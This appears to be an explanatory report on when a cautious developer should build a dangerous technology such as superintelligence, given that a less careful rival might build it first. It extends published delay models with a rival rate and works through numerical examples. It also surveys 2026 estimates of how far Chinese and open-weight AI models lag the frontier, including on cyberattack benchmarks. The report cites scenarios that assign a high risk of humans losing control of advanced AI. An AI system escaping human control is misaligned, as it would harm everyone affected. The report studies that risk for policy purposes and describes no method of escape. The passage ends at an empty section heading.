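# The risk that a less cautious developer builds a dangerous technology first: estimating it as a cost of delay

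## The decision to wait and the dangers of waiting

Some technologies could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone builds or uses them. If research is steadily making such a technology safer, a careful developer has a reason to wait. But waiting leaves the world exposed to existing dangers that the technology might have removed, and someone less careful may build it first. Philosophers and economists have worked out fairly simple models of how long to wait when nobody else can build the technology. They have done much less to estimate the risk that a less careful developer builds it first, although that risk is central to current arguments about slowing down AI.

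Here, a *crossing* is the first time anyone builds or deploys the dangerous technology. A *rival* is any developer or state that might make the crossing while the cautious party waits.

### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision to one faced by a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and this risk accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many more years in better health. A more skillful surgeon may be available later. Whether to wait depends on how much more skillful that surgeon would be and how fast the disease is progressing.

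The daily danger from the disease is a *state risk*, which comes from being in a vulnerable condition and grows with the time spent there. The danger on the operating table is a *step risk* or *transition risk*, which comes from moving to a new condition. Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He used the term "step risk"; the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used "transition risk", the more convenient term here, in *The Precipice* (2020). An asteroid strike is a state risk. If nobody tries to deflect asteroids, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 because there is one more year for it to happen in. A transition risk depends less on the passage of time. The danger starts when the transition starts, and postponing the transition may help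 or hurt.

Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, described state risks as ones to address quickly and transition risks as ones to manage carefully. That advice is sensible when the two risks are separate, but it is harder to apply to technologies that would end a state risk by creating a transition risk. A new biological capability might permanently protect people from pandemics but make one more likely for a few years. A geoengineering project might limit climate change or go badly wrong. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, might help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases if it does what its makers intend, but it could cause a catastrophe if it doesn't.

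### Hazard rates

Comparing a danger that accumulates with one that comes all at once requires a common unit. The usual tool is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month without the event is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The chance that the event happens within the year is therefore about 11 percent. Adding up the monthly risks gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because each month's risk only matters if the event hasn't already happened. The error is small over one year, but over ten years adding up the months gives an impossible 120 percent, when the correct figure is about 70 percent.

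In continuous time, if an event has a constant hazard rate h, the probability that it has not happened by time t is e^(−ht). If the rate changes, the area under its curve up to time t replaces ht. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call this area cumulative risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic analysis of technology and human survival. The rates of simultaneous, independent hazards add, so dangers of 0.1 and 0.2 percent a year together make 0.3 percent a year.

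The first rate to know for decisions about delay is the *background hazard*, r, which is the yearly rate of catastrophe from every cause except a crossing while the world waits.

### The best date when there is no rival

The simplest model of the trade-off is Binder's, from 2021, which Bostrom cites among the earlier work on timing. Binder was writing about superintelligence, but the model fits any dangerous technology that would bring lasting safety if it worked. Humanity faces a background hazard r, and a background catastrophe means extinction. Humanity can make the transition to the new technology whenever it chooses. The transition causes extinction with probability q, the transition risk, and makes humanity permanently safe with probability p = 1 − q. The only thing that counts in the model is the probability of reaching the safe outcome.

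Let S(t) be the probability that the world is still intact at time t. It falls at rate r, so dS/dt = −rS. A crossing at time t leads to safety with probability p(t) × S(t), because the world has to last until then and the crossing has to succeed. The derivative of that product is S × (dp/dt − rp), and it is positive as long as

(dp/dt) / p > r.

The left-hand side is the proportional gain in p, the chance of a good crossing. The rule is to wait while p is growing at a faster proportional rate than the background hazard is reducing the chance of survival, and to cross when the two rates are equal. If another year of work would raise p from 80 to 81 percent, the proportional gain is 1.25 percent, so the year is worth taking if the chance of some other catastrophe during it is below roughly 1.25 percent.

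Binder derives a threshold by assuming that the transition risk, q, shrinks exponentially at a rate k. Then dp/dt equals kq, and the best moment to go ahead comes when q has fallen to r / (r + k). In Binder's example, r is 0.1 percent a year and the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year, so the threshold is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1 percent. In that case, humanity should keep working on safety until the transition risk falls to the threshold, and then go ahead.

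At this pace, a risk that starts at 20 percent takes about 30 years to fall to the threshold. The background hazard lowers the chance of survival by about 3 percentage points over that time, and the total chance of reaching safety is 96 percent, compared with 80 percent for crossing at once. If the background hazard, r, is ten times higher, at 1 percent a year, and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 9 percent and the wait shrinks to about eight years. The total chance of reaching safety is then only 84 percent, so most of the benefit of waiting is lost.

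People in different positions may reasonably use different values of r. Binder noted that a government under threat of nuclear war cares about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's, so it will accept a riskier transition than would be good for the world. This can make published safety research backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts the transition risk from 15 percent to 8 percent. By the numbers above, humanity should still wait, but the threatened government, whose threshold is 9 percent, now has reason to go ahead. The technique has made things worse if other states would have used the extra years to restrain that government, but it has done no harm if the government would have gone ahead anyway when the risk reached 9 percent.

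In the model, if the background hazard is constant, crossing eventually is always better than never crossing, however dangerous the technology, because a world that waits forever is certain to succumb to something else. The rule is also local, so a developer who follows it may cross during a decade-long stall in safety research, even if a breakthrough would come afterward. Most importantly here, the model leaves out competing developers. Only one party can make the crossing, so humanity can prepare for 30 years without anyone else building the technology first.

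### A more detailed timetable

Bostrom's paper also assumes a single decision-maker but differs in many other ways. It considers the interests of people now alive, so the danger of waiting includes ordinary death from age and disease, which Bostrom puts at 2.5 percent a year. If that rate replaces Binder's and the pace of safety work stays the same, the acceptable transition risk is about 19 percent.

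Long waits are best when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, and mostly when the initial risk is very high. Very fast progress favors an early launch because the safety work is soon done. Very slow progress also favors one, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real thing and perhaps use it to help with the work. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, still fast for about a year, moderate for several years, and slight after that. Under many settings, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

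A further version adds safety tests, each of which the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best launch date then depends on the results, so the developer launches sooner if the tests go well and keeps working if they don't. Such crude tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

None of these equations includes a rival developer. Bostrom says that nobody has full control over the timing, and lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that the work continues elsewhere, perhaps among "less scrupulous actors". Another is that parties to an international agreement cheat through covert programs. He doesn't give a probability for either. This omission is especially serious for this plan because the most valuable months of waiting come just after the leader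 has a working system, and Bostrom estimates that the leader in AI is only a few months ahead.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give another reason to be wary of delay that doesn't depend on a rival. Suppose the hazard rate depends on how advanced technology is, and the world is passing through a dangerous stage with safer ones beyond it. Going slowly then means spending longer in danger. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, fifty years in that stage carry a total risk of about 5 percent, and twenty-five years about half that. The argument depends on there being a safer stage ahead, which they concede their simplest model gives no reason to expect. It also depends on every relevant technology speeding up together, vaccines as well as the means to engineer pathogens. And it applies to state risk; for transition risk, they find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. If a technology is a single gamble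 with fixed odds, taking the gamble sooner doesn't change the risk, whereas Binder argues for waiting on the grounds that the odds improve.

### Who waits, and who might not

Who the rivals are depends on who waits. A company that leads the field can use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Its rivals are all the other developers, at home and abroad, and Bostrom points out that such a pause ends by itself when one of them catches up. If a government imposes a moratorium on every company under its jurisdiction, the rivals are foreign states and the companies they host, and possibly the government's own military, if the moratorium exempts national security. A coalition of states leaves fewer rivals outside, but its members may cheat. Those that stay outside may also be more dangerous than the average developer. Bostrom warns that without tight enforcement, development would continue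 only in the least cooperative states and in secret programs.

To the cautious party, the possibility that a rival builds the technology first looks much like a state risk, since it could happen in any additional year of waiting. But if it does happen, it is a transition with its own odds. The rival might be far more reckless than the cautious party or only slightly more so, and the transition might still go well. The chance of being overtaken is therefore not enough to estimate the harm from being overtaken.

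Calls to pause AI development go back at least to 2023, and in 2026 they began to come from people who could act on them. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making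 the systems reliably do what people intend. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training schedule, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei still rejected an outright stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. It would pause research as soon as possible to seek one, and would resume only if the talks failed, moving as slowly as it could without losing to China. Both sides take the rival seriously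 but reach different conclusions about stopping. Settling their disagreement requires estimating how much a possible rival crossing should shorten the wait.

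## Adding the rival to the timing equation

Under Binder's rule, humanity should keep waiting as long as the proportional growth rate of p, the chance of a good crossing, exceeds the background hazard, r. The rule assumes that nobody else can cross during the wait. Dropping that assumption requires two more numbers. The *rival rate*, μ, is the yearly rate at which some rival crosses while the cautious party waits, and p_R is the probability that the rival's crossing goes well. The rival's transition risk is q_R = 1 − p_R. This report adds the extension that follows, which neither Binder nor Bostrom makes.

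### The equation

Let S(t) now be the probability that by time t the world is intact and no rival has crossed. Either a background catastrophe or a rival crossing can end the wait, so S falls at rate r + μ. If both rates are constant, S(t) = e^(−(r+μ)t).

Suppose the cautious party plans to cross at time T. Things can go well in two ways. The wait may last until T and the cautious party's own crossing may succeed, which has probability S(T) × p(T). Or a rival may cross first and succeed. The probability that a rival crosses in a short interval dt around time t is μ × S(t) × dt, and its crossing then goes well with probability p_R. Adding up all the intervals before T gives the total chance of a good outcome:

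V(T) = S(T) × p(T) + ∫₀ᵀ μ × S(t) × p_R dt.

Moving T slightly later changes this total at the rate

dV/dT = S × [dp/dt − (r + μ) × p + μ × p_R].

The term dp/dt is the gain from another moment of safety work. The next term is the loss from the chance that a catastrophe or a rival ends the wait, so that the cautious party never makes its own crossing. The last term gives back the rival crossings that turn out well. Dividing by p shows that waiting pays as long as

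(dp/dt) / p > r + μ × (1 − p_R / p).

If μ is zero, this is Binder's condition. Otherwise waiting has an extra yearly cost, the *rival term*. It is easier to interpret when written with the risks instead of the chances of success: μ × (q_R − q) / p. The difference q_R − q is the *safety gap*. If the rival's transition risk is 30 percent and the cautious party's is 20 percent, being overtaken raises the risk by 10 percentage points, because the cautious party would have taken a 20 percent risk anyway.

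If the rival is as safe as the cautious party, the rival term is zero, and the cautious party should plan to wait as long as it would without a rival. It would still be unfortunate if the rival crossed first, because that would cut short a wait that was making everyone safer. But crossing early to prevent this would also cut the wait short, at the same risk. If the rival is safer, the term is negative, so the chance that the rival goes first is a reason to wait.

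When there are several rivals, their terms add up, each with its own rate and safety gap. Suppose the total rival rate is 5 percent a year. Four-fifths of it comes from companies whose transition risk is 20 percent, the same as the cautious party's, and one-fifth from a reckless program whose risk is 70 percent. The average rival's risk is then 30 percent, but at this point the whole cost of waiting that rivals create comes from the reckless program, because the other companies have no safety gap, even though they are much more likely to get there first.

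If we add the whole rival rate to the background hazard without weighting it, we assume that every rival crossing ends in catastrophe.

### A worked example

With Binder's numbers, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and the cautious party's transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate k of 10 percent a year. We now add a rival whose transition risk stays at 30 percent and who crosses at a rate of 0.05 a year, for an average wait of 20 years.

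At first, safety work raises p by 2.5 percent a year in proportional terms (0.1 × 0.20 / 0.80). The rival term is about 0.6 percent a year (0.05 × 0.10 / 0.80), which is six times the background hazard, but waiting is still clearly worthwhile. Over time, the gains from safety work shrink, while the safety gap widens because only the cautious party is improving. After about 6.4 years, both sides of the condition are near 1.2 percent a year, and the cautious party should cross.

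The general solution is short. If q falls at the rate k and q_R is constant, the cautious party should go ahead when its transition risk reaches

q* = (r + μ × q_R) / (k + r + μ).

This acceptable risk is a weighted average of Binder's threshold, r / (r + k), and the rival's transition risk, which gets more weight as μ grows. In the example, it therefore lies between about 1 percent and 30 percent. Even a fast rival does not justify taking a larger risk than the rival would take, unless Binder's threshold is already higher than the rival's risk.

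| Rival rate per year | Acceptable risk | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.01 | 3.6% | 17 years | 91% |
| 0.05 | 10.6% | 6.4 years | 84% |
| 0.1 | 15.4% | 2.6 years | 81% |
| 0.5 | 25.1% | none | 80% |

At a rival rate of 0.5 a year, the acceptable risk is higher than the 20 percent the cautious party starts with, so that party should cross at once. The optimal wait falls to zero when the rival rate reaches about 0.19 a year.

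Ignoring the rival can be worse than not waiting at all. If μ is 0.05 and the cautious party plans to wait the 30 years that would be best without a rival, there is a 77 percent chance that the rival crosses first, and the total chance of a good outcome is 75 percent, compared with 80 percent for crossing immediately. But treating every rival crossing as a catastrophe makes the cautious party wait too little. It raises the acceptable risk from 10.6 to 34 percent, so the party would cross immediately and lose the 4 percentage points that a wait of 6.4 years would have gained.

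These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rival never gets safer. Suppose instead that the rival's risk is always one and a half times the cautious party's, perhaps because the rival can copy published safety methods. Its risk still starts at 30 percent, but then falls in proportion to the cautious party's. With μ at 0.05, the acceptable risk drops to 1.3 percent and the best wait is 27 years, close to Binder's 30.

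### When a safe crossing does not end the danger

All of this assumes that the first safe crossing ends the danger for good, but it might not. The United States built the first atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Let *closure*, c, be the probability that a first safe crossing ends the danger from later crossings by others. This could happen because the new technology protects against dangerous versions of itself, or because whoever has it can stop others from building it.

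Suppose that if closure fails, the rival crosses later with the same odds as before. Launching is then worth p × [c + (1 − c) × p_R]. In the example, with no closure, an immediate launch has a 56 percent chance of ending well (0.8 × 0.7). That is less than the 70 percent chance if the rival goes first and the cautious party stays out, because the world faces the risks of both launches instead of only the rival's.

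On the first day, the rival counts against waiting only if launching is worth more than 70 percent, which requires c to be above about 58 percent. This threshold is the cautious party's odds of catastrophe divided by the rival's, here 0.25 / 0.43, so it falls as the cautious party gets safer. When the cautious party's risk has fallen to 10.6 percent, the threshold is 28 percent. With μ at 0.05, the best wait is 6.4 years if c is 100 percent (full closure), about 11 years if c is 50 percent, and 34 years if c is zero.

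These figures rest on strong simplifications. They assume that the rival is certain to cross later and that a safe first crossing does not improve the rival's odds. They also assume that if the rival crosses first and succeeds, nobody else, including the cautious party, adds further danger. The 58 percent threshold results from that last assumption. If the cautious party would still cross after a safe rival crossing, with the same p and the same chance of closure, the advantage of going first becomes c × (p − p_R). The rival then always counts against waiting, but less as c falls. A party cautious enough to wait could presumably hold back after somebody else had succeeded, although a third developer might not.

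*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) shows how much closure matters in a more detailed simulation of two countries developing AI. Most of the numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which full-speed development carries a very high risk. The leader is six months ahead, and the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate. If the leader pauses for 12 months to work on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger from both, and 94 percent if the follower goes on to finish as well. If both countries pause for 24 months, the figures are 7 percent and 79 percent.

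Closure also changes which policy is best. Of the policies that Gan compares for a leader facing a racing follower, the 12-month pause leaves the least risk if the first arrival ends the danger. If it doesn't, the best policy is very slow development, with less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power going to research on new capabilities and a quarter going to safety, but this still leaves a 67 percent risk. It does best partly because slower progress gives the follower time to learn about safety too. Gan assumes each kind of closure in turn, so the simulation doesn't show which to expect. Anyone who argues that a careful developer must arrive first needs a separate argument that arriving first would stop later developers, or at least protect against them.

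### A rate or a deadline

A constant rival rate means that a rival who has not yet crossed has the same chance of crossing in the next month, however much time has passed. Economists have long used the same assumption for competing inventors because it keeps the mathematics simple. In *Rivalry and the Timing of Innovation*, Fethke and Birch (1982) called it the usual practice and developed an alternative for cases with many rivals.

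The assumption can make waiting look useless from the first day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyzes whether holding back an AI model that anyone could download gives defenders time to prepare before an adversary gets a substitute. In its model, both the defenders' preparations and the adversary's search finish at constant rates. Suppose the defenders need a year on average and the developer withholds the model for 12 months. By the paper's formula, the chance that the defenders finish in time is 61 percent if the adversary needs ten years on average, 43 percent if it needs one year, and 9 percent if it needs about five weeks. As the adversary's rate grows, the best delay falls to zero.

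A rival known to be two years behind poses a different danger from one with a constant rate of crossing, because it is very unlikely to cross next month and quite likely to cross in two years. In the running example, a constant rate of 0.5 a year means the rival takes two years on average, and the cautious party should cross at once, with an 80 percent chance of success. If the rival will instead cross in exactly two years, the cautious party can safely wait nearly that long, which lowers its risk to about 16 percent and raises the chance of a good outcome to 83 percent. The difference is larger for slow rivals. At a constant rate of 0.05 a year, the rival takes 20 years on average, and the cautious party does best to wait 6.4 years, with an 84 percent chance of a good outcome. If the rival is certain to cross in year 20, the cautious party can wait almost 20 years and raise that chance to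 95 percent.

The lead is then a limited allowance of time, and the main questions are how much of it to use and when. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models AI development this way, representing the rival only as a fixed limit on delay. The numbers again follow the AI Futures Project, which thinks that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. At full speed, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of losing control. At every stage along the way, the leader can be at most 12 months behind this full-speed schedule, because the rival could overtake it at any of them.

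Gan values a month of delay by comparing the danger that a month of safety research removes with the danger of running the current system for that month. The danger removed is the danger still ahead multiplied by the share of it that the research eliminates. At the start, the comparison strongly favors waiting because the current system is still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. If ordinary safety research continues during the pause, another month of delay stops being worthwhile just before month 16.

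Within the class of pauses that Gan studies, the best length is either zero or the whole lead, and an intermediate length can at most tie. In Binder's model, by contrast, waiting gradually stops being worthwhile. The models differ because safety research in Gan's model reduces the danger of waiting as well as the danger ahead. When the knowledge from that research keeps its value, the two dangers shrink in proportion, so if the first month of a pause is worthwhile, so is the next. Binder's background hazard is outside the developer's control and doesn't shrink. Adding such a hazard to Gan's model would eventually make further waiting not worthwhile, but a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year would hardly matter over 12 months.

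In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to move quickly to the capability and pause there. But the scenario assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage and that early lessons fully carry over to later systems. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts after about nine months. Even then, the remaining risk is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

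The allowance may also be too small. Gan considers a regulator who promises both to meet the deadline and to keep the industry's total monthly risk below a ceiling of about 5 percent. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous for that ceiling. At the assumed pace, research would need at least 17 months to close the gap. There are 30 months available, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan presents the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates.

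The 12-month deadline would be the same whether the rival was slightly less safe than the leader or far more reckless, so it doesn't show how much harm being overtaken would do. Suppose the cautious party in the running example had started at a 60 percent risk with a two-year lead. When the lead ran out, its risk would still be 49 percent, compared with the rival's 30 percent. Launching just in time to stay ahead would then make a catastrophe more likely than letting the rival go first. Meeting the deadline doesn't remove the risk from the rival either. In Gan's two-country simulation, 10 of the 29 points of risk that remain after the leader's pause come from the follower's systems, even though the follower never gets ahead.

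The equation can handle both cases if μ can change over time, because the condition for waiting depends only on the rival rate at the moment of decision. A constant rate suits rivals whose progress is hidden or depends on a lucky breakthrough. For a single follower that outsiders can observe, μ should be close to zero at first and rise steeply as the lead runs out. The rise is steeper when the lag is known more precisely.

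Uncertainty about the lag is a reason to stop early. Near the end of the two-year lead in the example, another month of safety work lowers the cautious party's risk by about 0.14 points, while being overtaken adds almost 14 points of risk. The extra month is therefore worthwhile only if the rival has less than about a 1 percent chance of crossing during it. So someone who thinks the rival is roughly two years behind, give or take six months, should not plan to use the full two years.

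### Whose success counts

The calculation so far values a good crossing equally whoever makes it. Governments and companies usually don't. If a party thinks that a rival's success is worth only a fraction v of its own, v × p_R replaces p_R in the equation, and the acceptable risk becomes

q* = [r + μ × (1 − v × p_R)] / (k + r + μ).

| Value of a rival's success, as a share of one's own | Acceptable risk at μ = 0.05 | Acceptable risk at μ = 0.5 |
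|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.6% | 25% |
| 80% | 15% | 37% |
| 50% | 22% | 54% |
| 0% | 34% | 83% |

With the slower rival, discounting the value of the rival's success by 20 percent cuts the best wait from 6.4 years to 2.7. If that success is worth less than about 59 percent of its full value, the party crosses at once. The effect is strong because the discount applies to the more likely outcome, the rival's success, which has a 70 percent chance. Halving the value of that success has the same effect on the decision as raising the rival's transition risk from 30 percent to 65 percent.

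With the discount, a rival adds to the loss from delay even when there is no safety gap. If the rival is always exactly as safe as the cautious party, an impartial judge would ignore it in choosing the date. But a party that values the rival's success at half its own loses an extra 2.5 percent a year by waiting when μ is 0.05. In the example, that loss alone cancels the whole initial gain from safety work.

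*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competing AI teams and calls this attitude "enmity". At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at full enmity, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Each team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, and the team with the best combination of skill and speed builds the first system. Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout the model. In one version, teams know nothing about anyone's skill, and skill varies as much as safety can. With two teams, the chance of disaster is 50 percent at full enmity and zero at half enmity. With five teams, it is 80 percent and 60 percent, respectively.

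Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies something close to the bottom row of the table. Two players decide when to deploy advanced AI, and the second to deploy gets almost nothing even if all goes well. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. The loss from a catastrophe therefore lowers the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount. It cancels when a player compares the two, so a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. Players then deploy even when their own expected return is negative. This conclusion depends heavily on the loser getting almost nothing. Tan finds that players have no incentive to deploy at a loss if they agree to give the loser a large enough share of the prize, which amounts to raising v. The loss from a catastrophe also cancels only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first, so the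 comparison includes no safety gap.

Scientists face a milder version of the same choice, because a researcher who keeps improving a result may see someone else publish it first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this problem in general terms. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, describe a trade-off between improving the work and risking preemption. Their model predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competition and are therefore the most rushed, and they test this in structural biology. A scientist who comes second loses much of the credit, so v is low for that scientist. But the discovery is about as useful to everyone else whoever publishes it, and rushing mostly makes it worse.

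An impartial judge may reject the discount for the same reason. If a rival's crossing leaves the world safe and its benefits widely shared, humanity loses nothing because another country or company made it. The rival can also apply the same discount in reverse, which would give each side a reason to hurry even if both were equally careful and every extra year made both safer.

The judge might accept a lower v if the rival's success would be worse for the world, for instance because it would put a dictatorship permanently in power. Amodei seems to be making this kind of claim when he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The claim needs its own evidence about what both the rival and the cautious party would do with the technology. An analyst who has already counted lasting dictatorship as a catastrophe in q_R can't also use it to lower v, because that would count the same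 harm twice. In the example, with μ at 0.05, raising q_R from 30 to 40 percent to account for dictatorship shortens the best wait from 6.4 years to about 3.6. Also discounting the remaining successes by 20 percent for the same reason would shorten it to about 1.1 years.

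## Measuring how far behind rivals are

When outsiders can observe a follower's progress, estimating the rival rate starts with the *raw lag*, or how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. In 2026, published estimates of China's raw lag in AI ranged from zero to about nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the estimates measure.

### Choosing a yardstick

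The simplest measure is the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) says that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7 percent gap between the best US and Chinese models. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent, the smallest on record.

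A difference in test scores doesn't measure how far behind a rival is in time, and its size depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a set of difficult cybersecurity challenges, DeepSeek scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. A test on which both models get nearly everything right can't show how far apart they are on harder work.

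A composite index puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. CAISI uses a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. To convert this gap into a time lag, CAISI looks for the date when US models first reached the trailing model's level.

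METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time. It found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about level with the frontier of late 2024. This measure is closer to real work than an exam score, but it gives no good estimate for 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a model some time after its release and that it skips some models. In *louismegatron's shortform*, louismegatron pointed out that METR's current set of tasks had no results for any Chinese model in spring 2026.

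Using METR's older data, louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match the leading US ones by attempting each task twice, and still cost less. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Two attempts with a 50 percent chance each give a 75 percent chance of at least one success. But a model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail again for the same reason. Somebody also has to recognize the successful attempt. The argument works best for tasks where success is obvious and one success is enough, such as breaking into a computer.

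For decisions about waiting, the best measure of a rival's lag is the dangerous capability itself, or the nearest thing to it that anyone can test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that within five months the Chinese company Z.ai had a model, GLM-5.3, with strong capabilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures support their account. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57 percent, although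 the two tests may have differed in their setup.

Even within cybersecurity, who is ahead can depend on which skill is tested. In the same figures from Z.ai, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 to 83.8 percent) but far lower at exploiting them (54.4 to 78.0 percent). If finding flaws were the dangerous step, these scores would show no lag.

### China and open-weight models

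Most measurements concern either Chinese models or *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identified the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It then found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

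This rule favors the follower. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. If the model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The lag can also be estimated from the average gap in scores, which was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months, and the interval runs from six months to just over nine. The four-month figure is relevant to someone worried that a rival might already be level, but six or seven months is a better central estimate.

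In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by seven months on average since 2023. The highest-scoring open-weight models in the 2026 comparison were Chinese, so Chinese models as a group can't have been further behind the frontier than open-weight ones. The averages for the two groups differ because they cover different periods and may use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up.

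CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, a set it committed to before seeing the results. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered Z.ai's previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a longer lag on the network attack, but treats that result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a comparison based on photographs of furniture assembly, which tests visual and spatial reasoning.

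| What was compared | Follower | Raw lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| General index, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| General ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| General ability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
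| Cyber ability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Short cyber tasks, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Long simulated attacks, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open-weight models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

These numbers show no clear trend. UK AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap was closing. Epoch's general figure for open-weight models rose slightly over a similar period, from three months to four. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Ahmed pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger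 model's answers.

### Biases in both directions

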